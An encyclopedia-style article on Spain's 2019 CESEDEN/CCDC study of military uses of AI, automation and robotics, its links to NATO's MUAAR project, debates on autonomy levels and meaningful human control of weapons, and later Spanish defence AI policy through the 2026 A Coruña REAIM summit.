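# Spain's study of the military uses of artificial intelligence, automation and robotics (CCDC, 2019–2020)

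## How the study came about, 2017–2020

*Usos militares de la inteligencia artificial, la automatización y la robótica (IAA&R)* ("Military uses of artificial intelligence, automation and robotics") is a 2019 Spanish study by seven authors. It came out of the Centro Conjunto de Desarrollo de Conceptos (CCDC), the joint centre that studies future operations and drafts concepts for Spain's army, navy and air force. In military usage, a concept is a proposal for how a force might operate with means that it does not yet have or has not yet learned to use. The Centro Superior de Estudios de la Defensa Nacional (CESEDEN), the defence ministry's college for senior defence studies, published the study.

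The CCDC writes about new technology to find out what the forces lack. According to its *Boletín informativo N.º 21* (2024), the work starts with a "military operational problem", meaning a deficiency or missing capability that hinders the joint force in its functions. Any body or authority in the armed forces can report one, and the centre studies and validates the proposals for a joint programme of concepts. The centre also works on doctrine and strategic foresight, and under its annual research plan for 2023 it produced a document on protecting troops against hostile uses of new technology. Much of the expertise comes from outside the centre. For *Entorno operativo 2035*, its forecast of the conditions in which Spanish forces will operate, it directed specialists from the armed forces, the Guardia Civil (Spain's militarised police), universities and industry.

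The third institution is the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos (IEEE), CESEDEN's strategic studies institute, founded in 1970 and unrelated to the engineers' association with the same initials. It is unclear whether the CCDC now reports to the Defence Staff, the joint military staff, directly or through CESEDEN. The CCDC's newsletters, up to at least its *Boletín 43* (2025), appear on the website of the Defence Staff, which lists the centre among its units. The centre could still be part of CESEDEN, because CESEDEN itself comes under the Defence Staff; the web page of the IEEE's *Working Documents* carries the logos of the ministry, the Defence Staff and CESEDEN, in that order.

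### Authors, date and editions

The bibliographic details come from a later article. *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (Flores Vivar, Gómez-de-Ágreda and Gómez-López, 2023) cites the study under the names of Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, J. M. Martínez, I. Mohíno Herranz, R. Barragán Montes, F. A. Marín Gutiérrez, E. Cubeiro Cabello and J. L. Aznar Lahoz, with 2019 as the year and CESEDEN as the publisher. Gómez de Ágreda, the first author listed, also co-wrote the article, so the citation is good evidence for the names and the title, but not independent evidence.

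The entry does not mention the CCDC. The omission is less surprising because the same reference list also credits CESEDEN with a 2020 text on the cognitive side of military operations that is stored in the CCDC's folder on the Defence Staff's website.

The entry cites a page on the website of the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos (IEEE) for the study itself. The address contains the code DIEEET04-2019 and a folder for November 2019, so the study went online in or around that month. The code probably marks it as the fourth of that year's working documents, a series that the IEEE ties to an annual research plan carried out with other bodies. There is no firm evidence of a printed edition in 2020. Flores Vivar and colleagues cite only the web page, although a 2020 printed edition would have been three years old by then and one of its authors was available to cite it.

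The entry gives no post or rank for any of the seven, and only surnames and initials for Gómez de Ágreda's six co-authors. His field is clear from his other titles in the same list, which are a 2020 journal article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, work on deepfakes from 2021, and the 2019 book *Mundo Orwell*, subtitled a survival manual for a hyperconnected world.

### Artificial intelligence, automation and robotics

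The terms "artificial intelligence", "automation" and "robotics" in the study's title overlap, but a machine can fit one without fitting the others. *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa* (2019), published by the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos at CESEDEN eight months before the study, had already defined artificial intelligence and the robot, but those definitions are not the study's.

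In the volume, **artificial intelligence** means a set of technologies for building systems that can sense, understand and act as the human mind would. The volume distinguishes "weak" AI, which performs one kind of task in a narrow setting, from "strong" AI, which would reproduce human intelligence more broadly. Its military chapters deal with weak AI because experts in 2019 disagreed on whether and when strong AI would arrive. One military example of weak AI is a neural network that uses sensor data to determine when a ship's machinery needs repair.

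**Automation** is the older and wider idea. It means that a machine carries out a step that a person used to perform, and the machine does not have to learn anything to do so. One example is an unmanned aircraft that takes off and lands without a pilot at the controls.

Robotics deals with machines that act on the physical world. The volume uses the definition of a robot given by the Real Academia Española, Spain's language academy, which is a programmable electronic machine that can handle objects and do work once reserved for people. Its military examples fit this definition more loosely. One is the Goliath, a small tracked demolition vehicle that German soldiers steered through a cable in 1944 and that was not programmable. The volume uses "intelligent robotics" only for robots with AI on board, which can act with a high degree of autonomy in changing surroundings.

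### What Spanish defence had written by March 2019

The IEEE's volume shows how far official Spanish thinking had developed when the CCDC published its study. José Manuel Roldán Tudela, a retired army major general, coordinated its group of eight people from the armed forces, universities and research institutes. None of the eight is among the CCDC study's seven authors, so CESEDEN had two separate teams working on almost the same subject within a year.

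José Javier Rainer Granados and Luis Rodríguez Baena, of the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja, wrote the opening history. It runs from the automata of antiquity to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with if-then rules. Gonzalo León Serrano, of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, wrote the second chapter, which covers the technology and its market at the time of the study.

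In the third chapter, José Carlos de la Fuente Chacón, another retired army major general, covered each military function in turn: command and control, intelligence, manoeuvre, fires, force protection and logistics. He warned that private companies were developing much of the relevant technology and could sell it to buyers other than states. He also said the armed forces urgently needed a prioritised list of AI applications that they could introduce quickly.

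Roldán Tudela's own chapter, the fourth, comes closest to a concept centre's way of working. He set out the strengths and weaknesses of military AI and robots, added the outside pressures for and against them, and used this analysis to work out how a force should use them. The strengths he listed were that they process large volumes of data quickly, resist fatigue, and are easy to copy once trained and to replace when lost. The main weakness was dependence on data. He gave the example of Project Maven, the American programme for analysing drone video. Its first prototype needed retraining six times in five days when the US military moved it to Africa, because its original data came from another part of the world. He noted that such a system might mistake a palm tree for a person. The outside pressures in favour included escalation, since a country that renounces these weapons cannot stop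 others from using them. The pressures against included public fear of "killer robots" and the hostility that armed machines would arouse among local people.

Juan Antonio Moliner González, an air force general, discussed the ethics of military AI in the fifth chapter, including the demand for meaningful human control over weapons.

Félix Arteaga of the Real Instituto Elcano, a think tank in Madrid, closed the volume with a survey of the international setting. In October 2017 the European Council had asked the European Commission for a common approach to AI, and by April 2018 Spain had agreed with 22 other member states and Norway to work together on AI. In his survey, which has no section on Spain, Arteaga counted the United States, China, Russia and Israel as the advanced military players, followed by France, the United Kingdom, Germany and the European Union.

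The group admitted in its conclusions that nobody had real experience of these systems in operations. It therefore recommended that armed forces write provisional concepts and try them out in exercises, war games and simulators. The CCDC exists to do this kind of work, so the recommendation is a plausible motive for the study, although no document connects the two.

### What it had funded

By then, AI projects had begun to receive modest funding. On 7 November 2019 Joaquín Catalá Lloret, of the ministry's armaments directorate, gave a talk on AI in weapon systems. In *Una evolución de los sistemas de armas con las tendencias actuales*, Catalá Lloret (2019) named one running project, SOPRENE (2018–2020), which applied neural networks to the maintenance of navy ships. The aim was condition-based maintenance, in which crews service a part when measurements show that it needs work, rather than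 on a fixed schedule. Other projects, from the 2018 round of COINCIDENTE, a ministry call for research proposals from industry, were still being contracted. They covered the maintenance of land vehicles, support for maritime surveillance, land operations and cyberdefence.

*A implantação da inteligência artificial no Exército Espanhol* (Eduardo, 2023), an article for a Brazilian army journal, also names two projects, CUSTODES and MANPREDIC. CUSTODES ran from 2019 to 2021 on a budget of €485,000 and developed image processing to detect threats in different conflict settings. MANPREDIC predicts breakdowns from sensor readings. Eduardo gives no starting date for it, so it is unclear whether it was one of the maintenance projects from the 2018 call.

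The directorate was interested in far more uses of AI than it had projects for, from radar and electronic warfare through unmanned vehicles and logistics to battlefield medicine and training simulators. Catalá Lloret gave several reasons why so little of this work existed. Many techniques need huge quantities of hand-labelled data, which often do not exist in defence. Civilian organisations find the best solution through open competitions, which are difficult to hold when the data are secret. Systems behave unpredictably on problems outside their training, and an enemy can hack them or corrupt the data they learn from. He added that AI solutions were often no better than classical methods, so the ministry had to accept that some projects would fail. Public funding for defence research had also shrunk over the previous decade, and he looked to new European programmes to make up part of the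 gap, with €90 million for 2017–2019 and €500 million for 2019–2020 across the whole Union.

In his talk he also referred his audience to the CCDC's text on 2035 for the future operating environment, which shows that the centre's forecasts reached the officials who plan what the forces will buy.

### The NATO project with the same name

The study's title closely matches the English name of a multinational project, Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Robotics (MUAAR), which NATO Allied Command Transformation described in a one-page fact sheet of the same name dated May 2019. Allied Command Transformation, in Norfolk, Virginia, is the NATO headquarters that prepares the alliance for future operations. It co-led MUAAR within the Multinational Capability Development Campaign (MCDC), a US-led series of projects in which partner countries develop and assess military concepts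 together.

NATO Allied Command Transformation justified the project by the prospect of a "fourth offset". In American defence planning, an offset is an advance that makes up for a disadvantage without matching the opponent weapon for weapon. The project would look for uses of AI, automation and robotics in eight areas: the electromagnetic spectrum, air and missile defence, logistics, space, cyberspace, air, land and sea.

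The main product was to be a compendium of present and future military tasks that could benefit from some combination of the three technologies. The project would also estimate which tasks could benefit immediately and which would bring the largest gains in efficiency, cost savings or lethality. Paperwork in a supply depot, for example, may be ready for automation now but save little, while a task with a much greater return may be years away. MUAAR would also examine the obstacles to adoption and how to overcome them. De la Fuente had asked for much the same ranking in Madrid two months earlier, and the obstacles Catalá Lloret described that November were of the kind the project meant to study.

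Several things suggest that the Spanish study was the country's contribution to MUAAR. Its title is a word-for-word translation of the campaign's name, apart from the articles that Spanish grammar requires. The abbreviation IAA&R follows the English AA&R, including the ampersand, which is unusual in Spanish. The dates fit, and a national concept centre is the natural partner for a multinational campaign to develop concepts. Spain was also active in multinational concept development at the time. Its defence ministry hosted the 2019 international conference on concept development and experimentation in Madrid from 29 to 31 October, just before or around the time the study went online. The conference had 291 delegates from more than 30 nations, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2019 International Concept Development & Experimentation Conference Synopsis* (2019).

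The Spanish study was probably linked to the NATO project, but the link is unconfirmed. Neither the May 2019 fact sheet nor its successor, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and Robotics* (2020), mentions Spain or the CCDC, and both list only NATO officers as contacts. A Spanish team could have borrowed the title and framing without formally taking part in the project.

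The later fact sheet dates from February 2020, about three months after the study went online, and still lists the compendium and the estimate of payback as future work. If the study did belong to MUAAR, it was therefore a national paper written while the project was under way, before the project's joint findings.

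## Machine autonomy and human control in the study

Little is known about how the study handled the question of how much a machine may do without a human decision. The web address in the citation did not open in December 2026, and searches by title, authors and the number DIEEET04-2019 found no other copy. The closest evidence is a 2023 article that the study's lead author, Gómez de Ágreda, co-wrote.

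In that article, Flores Vivar and colleagues describe the study as an in-depth work on the uses of AI in war that can be used to identify distinct applications and draw up a taxonomy. This suggests that it covers more than weapons. They do not report its chapters, its definition of autonomy, the levels of autonomy it distinguishes or its position on weapons that select and attack targets. Official Spanish statements on human responsibility, from 2023 on, are too late to be evidence of the study's position.

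Flores Vivar and colleagues also propose a taxonomy with four groups of military AI: displays of data that help commanders understand a situation and decide, content meant to influence an audience, devices that act directly on human perception (such as virtual reality), and algorithms that steer or support weapon systems. The weapons group ranges from remotely piloted craft, in which AI only helps with data and handling, to systems that leave people out of the decision altogether. It also includes unarmed logistics vehicles. The public, campaigners and regulators have focused mostly on weapons, but Flores Vivar and colleagues argue for treating all four groups in a similar way. The taxonomy is evidence of Gómez de Ágreda's thinking in 2023, and the study's chapters may be organized differently.

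### Two ways of grading autonomy

Military writers usually grade autonomy by how much control the human operator has. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before the machine carries it out. A person "on the loop" watches the machine act and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", the machine can operate without them once someone has started it.

Being on the loop means little if the operator cannot intervene in practice. To supervise a machine, the operator needs to understand the situation, have enough time to intervene and have a means of doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, sets out these requirements in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*.

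Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens developed a finer scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), an engineering paper about automation in general. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function of a system to a different degree.

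The scale has 10 steps. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 2 the machine offers a full set of options, at step 3 a short list and at step 4 a single suggestion. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. From step 7 on, the machine acts without waiting. At step 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at step 8 only on request, and at step 9 only if it "decides" to. At step 10 it acts without regard to the person. These descriptions best fit the choice of an action. For the other functions, the scale is a looser range from fully manual to fully automatic.

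The two ways of grading partly match. For the choice of an action, steps 1 to 5 keep a person in the loop, step 6 puts the person on the loop and step 10 puts the person out of the loop. Steps 7 to 9 are harder to place, because someone who learns of a shot only after it is fired can't stop it but may be able to stop the next one.

No source shows which of the two the study uses. Flores Vivar and colleagues mention the Parasuraman scheme shortly after citing the study, but do not link the scheme to it. They consider the scheme valuable and still reasonably current, though more technical than operational, and complement it with their own taxonomy of how forces employ AI. In a note they add that the phase of a decision in which a machine has autonomy matters more than the degree of autonomy, and that even very limited autonomy can escape ethical or legal criteria. This is close to the reasoning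 behind grading each function separately.

### An illustration: a ship's air defence

The difference between the two ways of grading is easiest to see in a single system, such as a hypothetical warship's defence against incoming missiles. In one mode, an operator must approve each shot. In the automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless the operator stops it in time. The grades below are illustrative and do not come from the study or from measurements of a real ship.

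| Function | Operator approves each shot | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information: radar finds and tracks objects | 8 | 8 |
| Analysing it: a computer classifies the objects and ranks the threats | 8 | 8 |
| Choosing an action: whether to fire, and at what | 5 | 6 |
| Carrying it out: the launcher fires and the interceptor homes in | 8 | 8 |

Three of the four grades are the same in both modes, and the average rises only from 7.25 to 7.5, so a single score for the whole system would barely reflect the change. The label "autonomous" doesn't distinguish the modes either, since the machine performs most of the work in both. But the change matters a great deal, because if the operator does nothing, the ship holds its fire in the approval mode and launches a missile in the automatic mode.

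The legal description of the ship may also change with the mode. *Inteligencia artificial, sistema de armas y control humano*, an article on AI in weapon systems, quotes a 2016 ICRC definition under which an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets "without human intervention". By that definition, the ship has an autonomous weapon only while the crew has automatic mode on, even though the equipment stays the same.

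The British Ministry of Defence treats autonomy as a spectrum, from machines under direct human operation to machines that act without it. A spectrum allows for degrees of autonomy, but placing the whole ship at one point on it would hide variation within the ship, as an average does. British doctrine has also used the word "autonomous" more narrowly than the ICRC. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the ministry's 2017 doctrine publication, reserved it for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent and called systems that follow preset rules "automated". The ship's automatic mode would therefore be automated, not autonomous, in British terms. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a committee of the British parliament, recommended that the government move its definition closer to those of the United States and the ICRC to make diplomatic discussions more productive. States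 that use different definitions can agree to restrict "autonomous" weapons and still disagree about which weapons the restriction covers.

### The lead author's argument

Gómez de Ágreda's personal position is easier to establish than the study's. In *Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems*, a paper in *Telecommunications Policy*, Gómez de Ágreda (2020) gave his own view, not that of the CCDC or his six co-authors.

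Most AI technologies are dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes. Rutger Doting and Zeger Mouw's summary of the paper gives the example of the exoskeleton, a powered frame that can help a disabled person walk or make a soldier stronger and faster. Most ethical codes for AI deal with civilian uses and largely ignore weapons. Gómez de Ágreda therefore asked whether the ethics of autonomous weapons should also cover every AI technology that could end up in one. He thought freezing research was neither possible nor desirable, but he also rejected leaving things as they were.

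He then compared general codes with military ones. According to Doting and Mouw, he found six principles that most of them share: beneficence (AI should do people good), human dignity, privacy, human autonomy, fairness and explainability. Some of them become harder to apply in war:

- Beneficence is uncertain, because a system might predict targets better than people do but might also reduce a decision to "go" or "no go", which could escalate a situation.
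- Dignity raises the question of whether a machine may decide who dies.
- Human autonomy, which here means a person's freedom to decide, depends on whether the person or the robot pulls the trigger. Even with a person in the loop, AI may influence that person's opinion.
- Fairness, which in civilian life is mostly about biased data, extends to the proportionate use of weapons.

Gómez de Ágreda concluded that most of these principles apply to human use of AI in general, provided that people understand how the algorithms work and retain enough control. People then keep their full agency and remain morally responsible, whether the purpose is civilian or military. According to Doting and Mouw, he would extend the principles for lethal weapons to other AI because he regards the coercion of people by AI systems as a hostile act.

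Gómez de Ágreda pursued the idea in *Ética del ecosistema híbrido cognitivo entre el espacio físico y el ciberespacio* (2021), his doctoral thesis at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid. He drew common principles from more than a hundred AI ethics codes and devoted a chapter to lethal autonomous weapons as the most extreme case. He warned that digital techniques for manipulating perception and emotion also threaten freedom, even though they do not kill. The 2023 taxonomy reflects the same concern in its groups for influence and for direct action on human perception.

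The 2020 argument depends on two demanding conditions. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and its designers may be unable to explain a particular output. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, a paper from Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, warns of the problems that arise when nobody can effectively understand or explain how a technology works. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) asks whether operators know that a system is reliable and suits the context, which is a more practical test. A ship's crew could meet it through trials and training without being able to explain every calculation. But the test requires less than full understanding, and it fails when the system meets conditions that the trials did not include.

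The condition that people retain "enough" control does not specify how much is enough. The requirement is usually called meaningful human control, which means that people must understand a weapon well enough, and have enough power over it, to answer for its use. Governments had not agreed on the details when the study was written. In 2018 the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons concluded that the concept needed further elaboration and clarification. Two years later the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC still treated human control as a fundamental issue in deciding what limits these weapons need (SIPRI, 2020).

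Gómez de Ágreda's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as quoted by Doting and Mouw, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "with limited human intervention", where the 2016 ICRC definition has "without". This makes the question of quantity more pressing, because an operator who only approves shots arguably provides limited intervention, and his definition could therefore include the ship in both its modes.

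### When the supervisor has seconds

The main objection to relying on human supervision is that a person with seconds to decide may simply approve the machine's choice. As a rough example, suppose the imaginary ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, and the ship must destroy it at least 5 kilometres out. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers those 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. The interceptor, at 900 metres per second, needs about 6 seconds to reach the meeting point. If the computer takes 5 seconds to confirm and classify the target, the operator has about 39 seconds to decide. If the incoming missile also flies at 900 metres per second, it covers the 15 kilometres in about 17 seconds, and the operator has only about 6.

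An operator can press a button in 6 seconds, but can hardly check the radar picture against other information in that time. The time limit therefore undermines the approval mode as well as the automatic one. In approval mode the operator formally makes each decision, but the computer has chosen the target and presented the evidence for it. If the operator approves two hundred recommendations in a row, no one can tell from the record alone whether the computer was right every time or the operator had stopped checking. *Inteligencia artificial, sistema de armas y control humano* similarly argues that, for weapons in general, the interaction between people and machines already compromises human control, and that this is a more important problem than the future arrival of fully autonomous machines.

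Despite this objection, the two modes still differ. In the approval mode, the system does not fire if an overwhelmed operator does nothing. This protects an airliner that the computer has mistaken for a missile, but the ship could be lost if the threat is real. Choosing a mode therefore partly means deciding which mistake is worse, and the crew can decide this before any missile appears.

The usual reply to the objection, which also rests on that possibility, is that people can set limits beforehand on targets, area and duration. The captain could allow automatic fire only at fast, low-flying objects, in one sector with no civilian air route, and for the next twenty minutes. People would then make the important judgements during planning, when there is time to look at charts and ask for advice. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* compares this to an expert archer,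 who cannot steer an arrow in flight but controls the shot by preparing it, sensing the wind and waiting for a lull.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) takes this approach further. It acknowledges that the term "meaningful human control" is contentious and asks whether such control is possible over very fast actions. It suggests thinking in terms of command instead, with "advance control directives" to keep people morally and legally responsible for what the weapon does. On this view, a commander could be responsible for an action without approving it as it happens.

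This kind of responsibility requires more than signing an order. *Hacia un marco ético para las guerras algorítmicas* (2025), an article in Fundación Telefónica's magazine *Telos*, describes an approach that holds commanders responsible for the effects of the lethal autonomous weapons they deploy, even if they do not directly initiate the lethal action. The article then raises the question of what remains of accountability if speed and complexity exceed the human capacity to intervene. ICRC (2018) went further and insisted that people must retain agency and intent in decisions to kill, injure and destroy. In its view, human involvement in developing, deploying and activating the weapon is not enough.

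Advance limits can meet that demand only if they are tight enough for the commander to foresee what the weapon will attack. A commander who orders a weapon to fire at incoming missiles in an empty sector for twenty minutes can predict most of what it will hit. But if the order is to attack military vehicles anywhere in a province for a week, the weapon will encounter ambulances, refugees and surrendering soldiers whom the commander could not have foreseen. The ICRC holds that the need for direct human control grows with the complexity of the task and the surroundings, especially where people could die. The reply is therefore convincing for the ship in open water but much weaker for a weapon that searches for targets in a populated area.

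## The recommendations, the reception and what Spain did next, 2020–2026

No known source gives the study's recommendations to the Spanish armed forces, the reasons for them or the bodies meant to act on them, and the study may not have made any formal recommendations. The CCDC looks for missing capabilities, so advice on how to supply them would have been natural, but a survey of possible uses can also end without any. Other Spanish authors gave advice in 2019, but that advice, such as de la Fuente's call for a prioritised list of applications, is from the IEEE's volume, not the study.

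Later policy does not show what the missing recommendations were. It would be circular to assume that the study recommended a measure found in the defence ministry's 2023 AI strategy, then treat that measure as evidence of the study's influence. Citations of the study and the sources that Spanish officials named for their policies are better evidence of its effect.

### Who has cited the study

The study's only known citation is in the 2023 taxonomy by Flores Vivar and colleagues, and Gómez de Ágreda co-wrote both works. Five of the taxonomy's just over fifty references are to his works, including the study. The three authors cite it as a help in identifying applications, not for a specific finding or proposal. The citation shows that Gómez de Ágreda still found the study useful four years later, but it is little evidence of what other readers thought of it.

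On 18 May 2022, the army held a conference in Granada on AI in military decisions, which was a good opportunity to use the study. The proceedings, the Ejército de Tierra's *El proceso de la decisión en la era digital* (2022), summarise talks by generals, officials, academics, a judge and a Telefónica manager. The speakers included De la Fuente and Catalá Lloret, who had both worked on military AI in 2019. The study does not appear in the summaries, although participants referred to the European Union's draft AI regulation, UNESCO's recommendations and a paper on future forces from the army's training and doctrine command, MADOC.

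One remark in Granada may refer to the study. General José María Millán Martínez, then head of CESTIC, the ministry's centre for information and communications systems, listed CESEDEN's work among current efforts towards the ethical use of AI. But he named no text and spoke of work in progress, while the study was two and a half years old. The proceedings have no bibliography, so the study's absence from them is weak evidence that the speakers did not know it.

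The study's absence from a 2023 article by Pareja Pérez, an infantry colonel at MADOC, is more telling. *Usos, retos y oportunidades de la inteligencia artificial en el Ejército* covers the army's uses for AI, AI ethics and Spain's position on autonomous weapons. Its twelve references include 2022 papers by E. Cubeiro Cabello, on cyberspace in the Ukraine war, and F. Marín Gutiérrez, on Russian disinformation, who are almost certainly the study's co-authors of those names. Pareja Pérez therefore read recent work by two members of the team but did not cite their joint study, although it was much closer to his subject.

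In 2024, CESEDEN's Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos returned to AI with *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos*. Gómez de Ágreda wrote the chapter on the defence of South Korea and Japan. The other eight chapters cover subjects such as the Ukraine war, military intelligence, space and AI's environmental footprint, and none of them is about the Spanish forces. In the opening chapter, Eduardo Olier Arenas called the volume a beginning and hoped that more specific analyses would follow, although CESEDEN had already published two long works on military AI in 2019. It is unclear whether any chapter cites the CCDC study, and a citation by Gómez de Ágreda would be another self-citation.

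The study has no known published criticism. Given how few citations it has, this probably reflects a small readership more than general agreement. Citations may also understate its use, because the CCDC writes mainly for the armed forces, and staff officers can use a paper's ideas without citing it publicly.

### What the army wanted from AI, 2020–2022

The first major policy document after the study was the defence ministry's 2020 technology and innovation strategy. According to Pareja Pérez, it identified AI research and development as one of the national initiatives most relevant to defence. The timing would have allowed the strategy's drafters to use the study, but no source connects the two.

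In 2021 MADOC, the Universidad de Granada and Isdefe, a state-owned engineering consultancy, carried out two further studies for the army. One analysed AI trends for the force of 2035 and the other examined how to introduce AI into the army. These studies fit the army's planning more directly than the CCDC's did. The army may have needed more detail than a study for all three services could provide.

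The army's plan for 2035, *Fuerza 35*, has six areas of application:

- **Command and control.** AI would compile reports from a growing number of sensors, because the army expects to collect far more information than its analysts can process.
- **Logistics.** Data from vehicles, workshops and warehouses would help predict breakdowns and shortages.
- **Cyberspace.** AI would help detect incidents, find vulnerabilities and choose a response.
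- **Information operations.** It would tailor messages to each audience and could also create false networks, images or videos to deceive an enemy.
- **Autonomous vehicles.** They would enter mined areas, tunnels and cities in place of soldiers. The army is particularly interested in swarms, including groups in which people control only the lead vehicle from a distance.
- **Weapons.** AI would help locate targets, choose a suitable weapon and limit collateral damage. It could also counter an enemy's autonomous systems, although identifying them without accidentally killing people would be difficult.

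The army ruled out lethal weapons that work entirely without human intervention. The ministry supported weapons with some autonomy as long as a human operator took part or kept control, and it wanted a ban on those without meaningful human control. It also distinguished autonomy from automation, and considered automation indispensable because there is little time to react to an attack. In the Spanish view, too much human control could make a system less effective, so the difficulty was deciding how much was enough.

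Pareja Pérez proposed a risk scale modelled on the European Union's draft AI regulation. It would prohibit weapons that kill without human intervention and systems that cannot protect non-combatants. It would not restrict AI that helps identify targets, guide weapons or respond to autonomous weapons if a person could intervene at some point. He raised the idea of an authority to classify systems and set the control each requires. Rules of engagement would then name the permitted systems and the people responsible, and a log would record who authorised their use.

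His proposal does not remove the problem of the overwhelmed supervisor. He acknowledged that the person who makes the final decision may be choosing among options that a machine built from information nobody can check. He also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system even when its results make no sense.

Targeting is the process of selecting, identifying and locating a target, deciding how and when to attack it, estimating collateral damage and assessing the result. In Granada, General João Pedro Boga de Oliveira Ribeiro, deputy commander of the NATO rapid reaction corps in Spain, said that a headquarters like his and its subordinate units may go through this process 600 times in a day, with a response time of about 3 to 10 minutes. That is an average of one target every 2.4 minutes, so between one and four would be in progress at any moment if they were spread evenly. In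 intense combat they would come in bursts. AI could shorten the process and reduce mistakes, as Boga hoped, but if commanders used the time saved to attack more targets, each decision would get no more human attention than before.

Luis Jiménez Muñoz of the Centro Criptológico Nacional, Spain's national cryptology centre, described a more technical obstacle. Developers have to translate laws and ethical principles into specifications, training data and a decision-making model. His centre was building two pilot systems to detect cyberattacks, and their training data had to resemble real network traffic as closely as possible. To collect real traffic, the centre would have had to break internal encryption or look at private information, so it needed realistic artificial data instead. Privacy rules can therefore affect how well a system works by limiting the data available to train it.

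### The 2023 AI strategy

In February 2023 the government raised CESTIC to the rank of a general directorate. It justified the change partly by citing NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept and the importance the alliance gives to digital transformation and emerging technology (BOE, 2023).

The ministry's AI strategy followed the same year through Resolution 11197/2023 of the secretary of state for defence. Its full title translates as "Strategy for the development, implementation and use of artificial intelligence in the Ministry of Defence". The most detailed official account of it is Spain's *La inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar y sus implicaciones* (April 2025), a submission to the United Nations. The strategy directs AI towards operations, intelligence, logistics, cybersecurity and decision support. Its four pillars are data management, infrastructure, research and innovation, and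 the training, recruitment and retention of skilled people.

Seven principles govern this work. Six correspond to the principles for responsible use that NATO has adopted.

| Principle | What it requires | On NATO's list |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Compliance with national and international law, including the laws of war and human rights | Yes |
| Human responsibility and accountability | Clear human supervision, so that someone answers for the result | Yes |
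| Intelligibility and traceability | Applications that the relevant staff can understand, with methods and sources open to audit | Yes |
| Reliability and transparency | Well-defined uses, and testing throughout the system's life | Yes, as reliability |
| Governability | Means of detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off | Yes |
| Bias mitigation | Every necessary measure to minimise errors and bias | Yes |
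| Privacy | Protection of personal privacy from the design stage onwards | No |

In one passage of the submission, Spain rules out delegating the final decision to machines, but in another it undertakes only that critical decisions will not be left "exclusively" to AI. The imaginary warship's automatic mode might satisfy the second wording, because an operator could still stop the shot, but it would be hard to reconcile with the first. The ministry's earlier position, which accepted either an operator's participation or human control in the process, was closer to the second. Spain has committed itself to human control but has not settled whether a person must approve every attack.

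Spain gave more detail on testing. Developers are to test each system in surroundings unlike those it was trained in, and in changing scenarios to see how far its behaviour departs from what is acceptable. These tests address the kind of failure Project Maven had in Africa. The ministry also planned constant audits, defences against corrupted training data and backup plans for systems that fail. Operators would learn the systems' limits so they could intervene when something went wrong.

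Much of this was still in preparation in April 2025. The ministry was drafting its rules and a guide to good practice, and was working towards having recognised bodies certify AI systems. A few months later Millán Martínez, by then a lieutenant general, still considered it urgent to establish solid ethical and legal frameworks. In *Conferencia inaugural*, a lecture on AI and defence, he tied the need for them to preserving human dignity (Millán Martínez, 2025). His position had changed little since Granada, where he had called legal regulation a great challenge.

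It is also unclear who carries out the strategy day to day. The Defence Staff has an Artificial Intelligence Reference Centre (CRIA) within the Joint Cyber Command, but Spain did not mention it to the United Nations.

### Ground robots and the A Coruña summit

On 6 October 2025 the secretary of state for defence and the director general of the Centro para el Desarrollo Tecnológico y la Innovación (CDTI), a public agency for technology and innovation, signed an agreement on ground robotics. BOE published the text on 13 November in its *Resolución de 6 de noviembre de 2025, de la Subsecretaría* (2025). The agreement provides for pre-commercial procurement, in which a public body pays companies for research and development before a finished product is on sale. The forces might later buy the resulting robots, but the agreement is not an order for a fleet.

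Pre-commercial procurement suits a technology whose military value is still uncertain, because the ministry can compare prototypes and drop an approach that fails before equipping units with it. Catalá Lloret had described a similar policy in Granada, saying that the ministry started with specific problems in the forces and used short projects to learn whether a solution deserved more work. The only known connection between the CCDC study and the agreement is their shared subject, robotics.

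Spain's most visible step was diplomatic. REAIM is a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Spain endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and the plan of action presented in Seoul in 2024. It also offered to host the next summit. In April 2025 it still expected to do so that year, but the summit took place in A Coruña in February 2026.

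More than 1,000 people from about 85 delegations took part in the summit, according to the Ministerio de Defensa (2026), which organised it with the foreign ministry. Alongside the debates, companies demonstrated AI tools in an exhibition area. Attendance is a poor measure of agreement, since a delegation can take part without endorsing the outcome.

Defence minister Margarita Robles called AI essential in any scenario but stressed its ethical component and the search for peace. The chief of the Defence Staff warned that AI "must be an enabler, not a substitute for human responsibility" (González, 2026, *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an "ethical component"*). Both statements agree with the 2023 strategy but do not help a commander decide whether to let a weapon fire without individual approval. The level of human control Spain considers sufficient therefore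 remained as vague as before.

### Did the study influence Spanish policy?

No known document links the study to any of these measures. Without the study's recommendations, it is impossible to tell which measures match them, and the study's earlier date is little evidence of influence. Support for human control in both the study and later policy would also be weak evidence, because that view was already common in the debate. A more distinctive proposal that appeared in both, such as a particular new body or a way of classifying systems, would be much better evidence.

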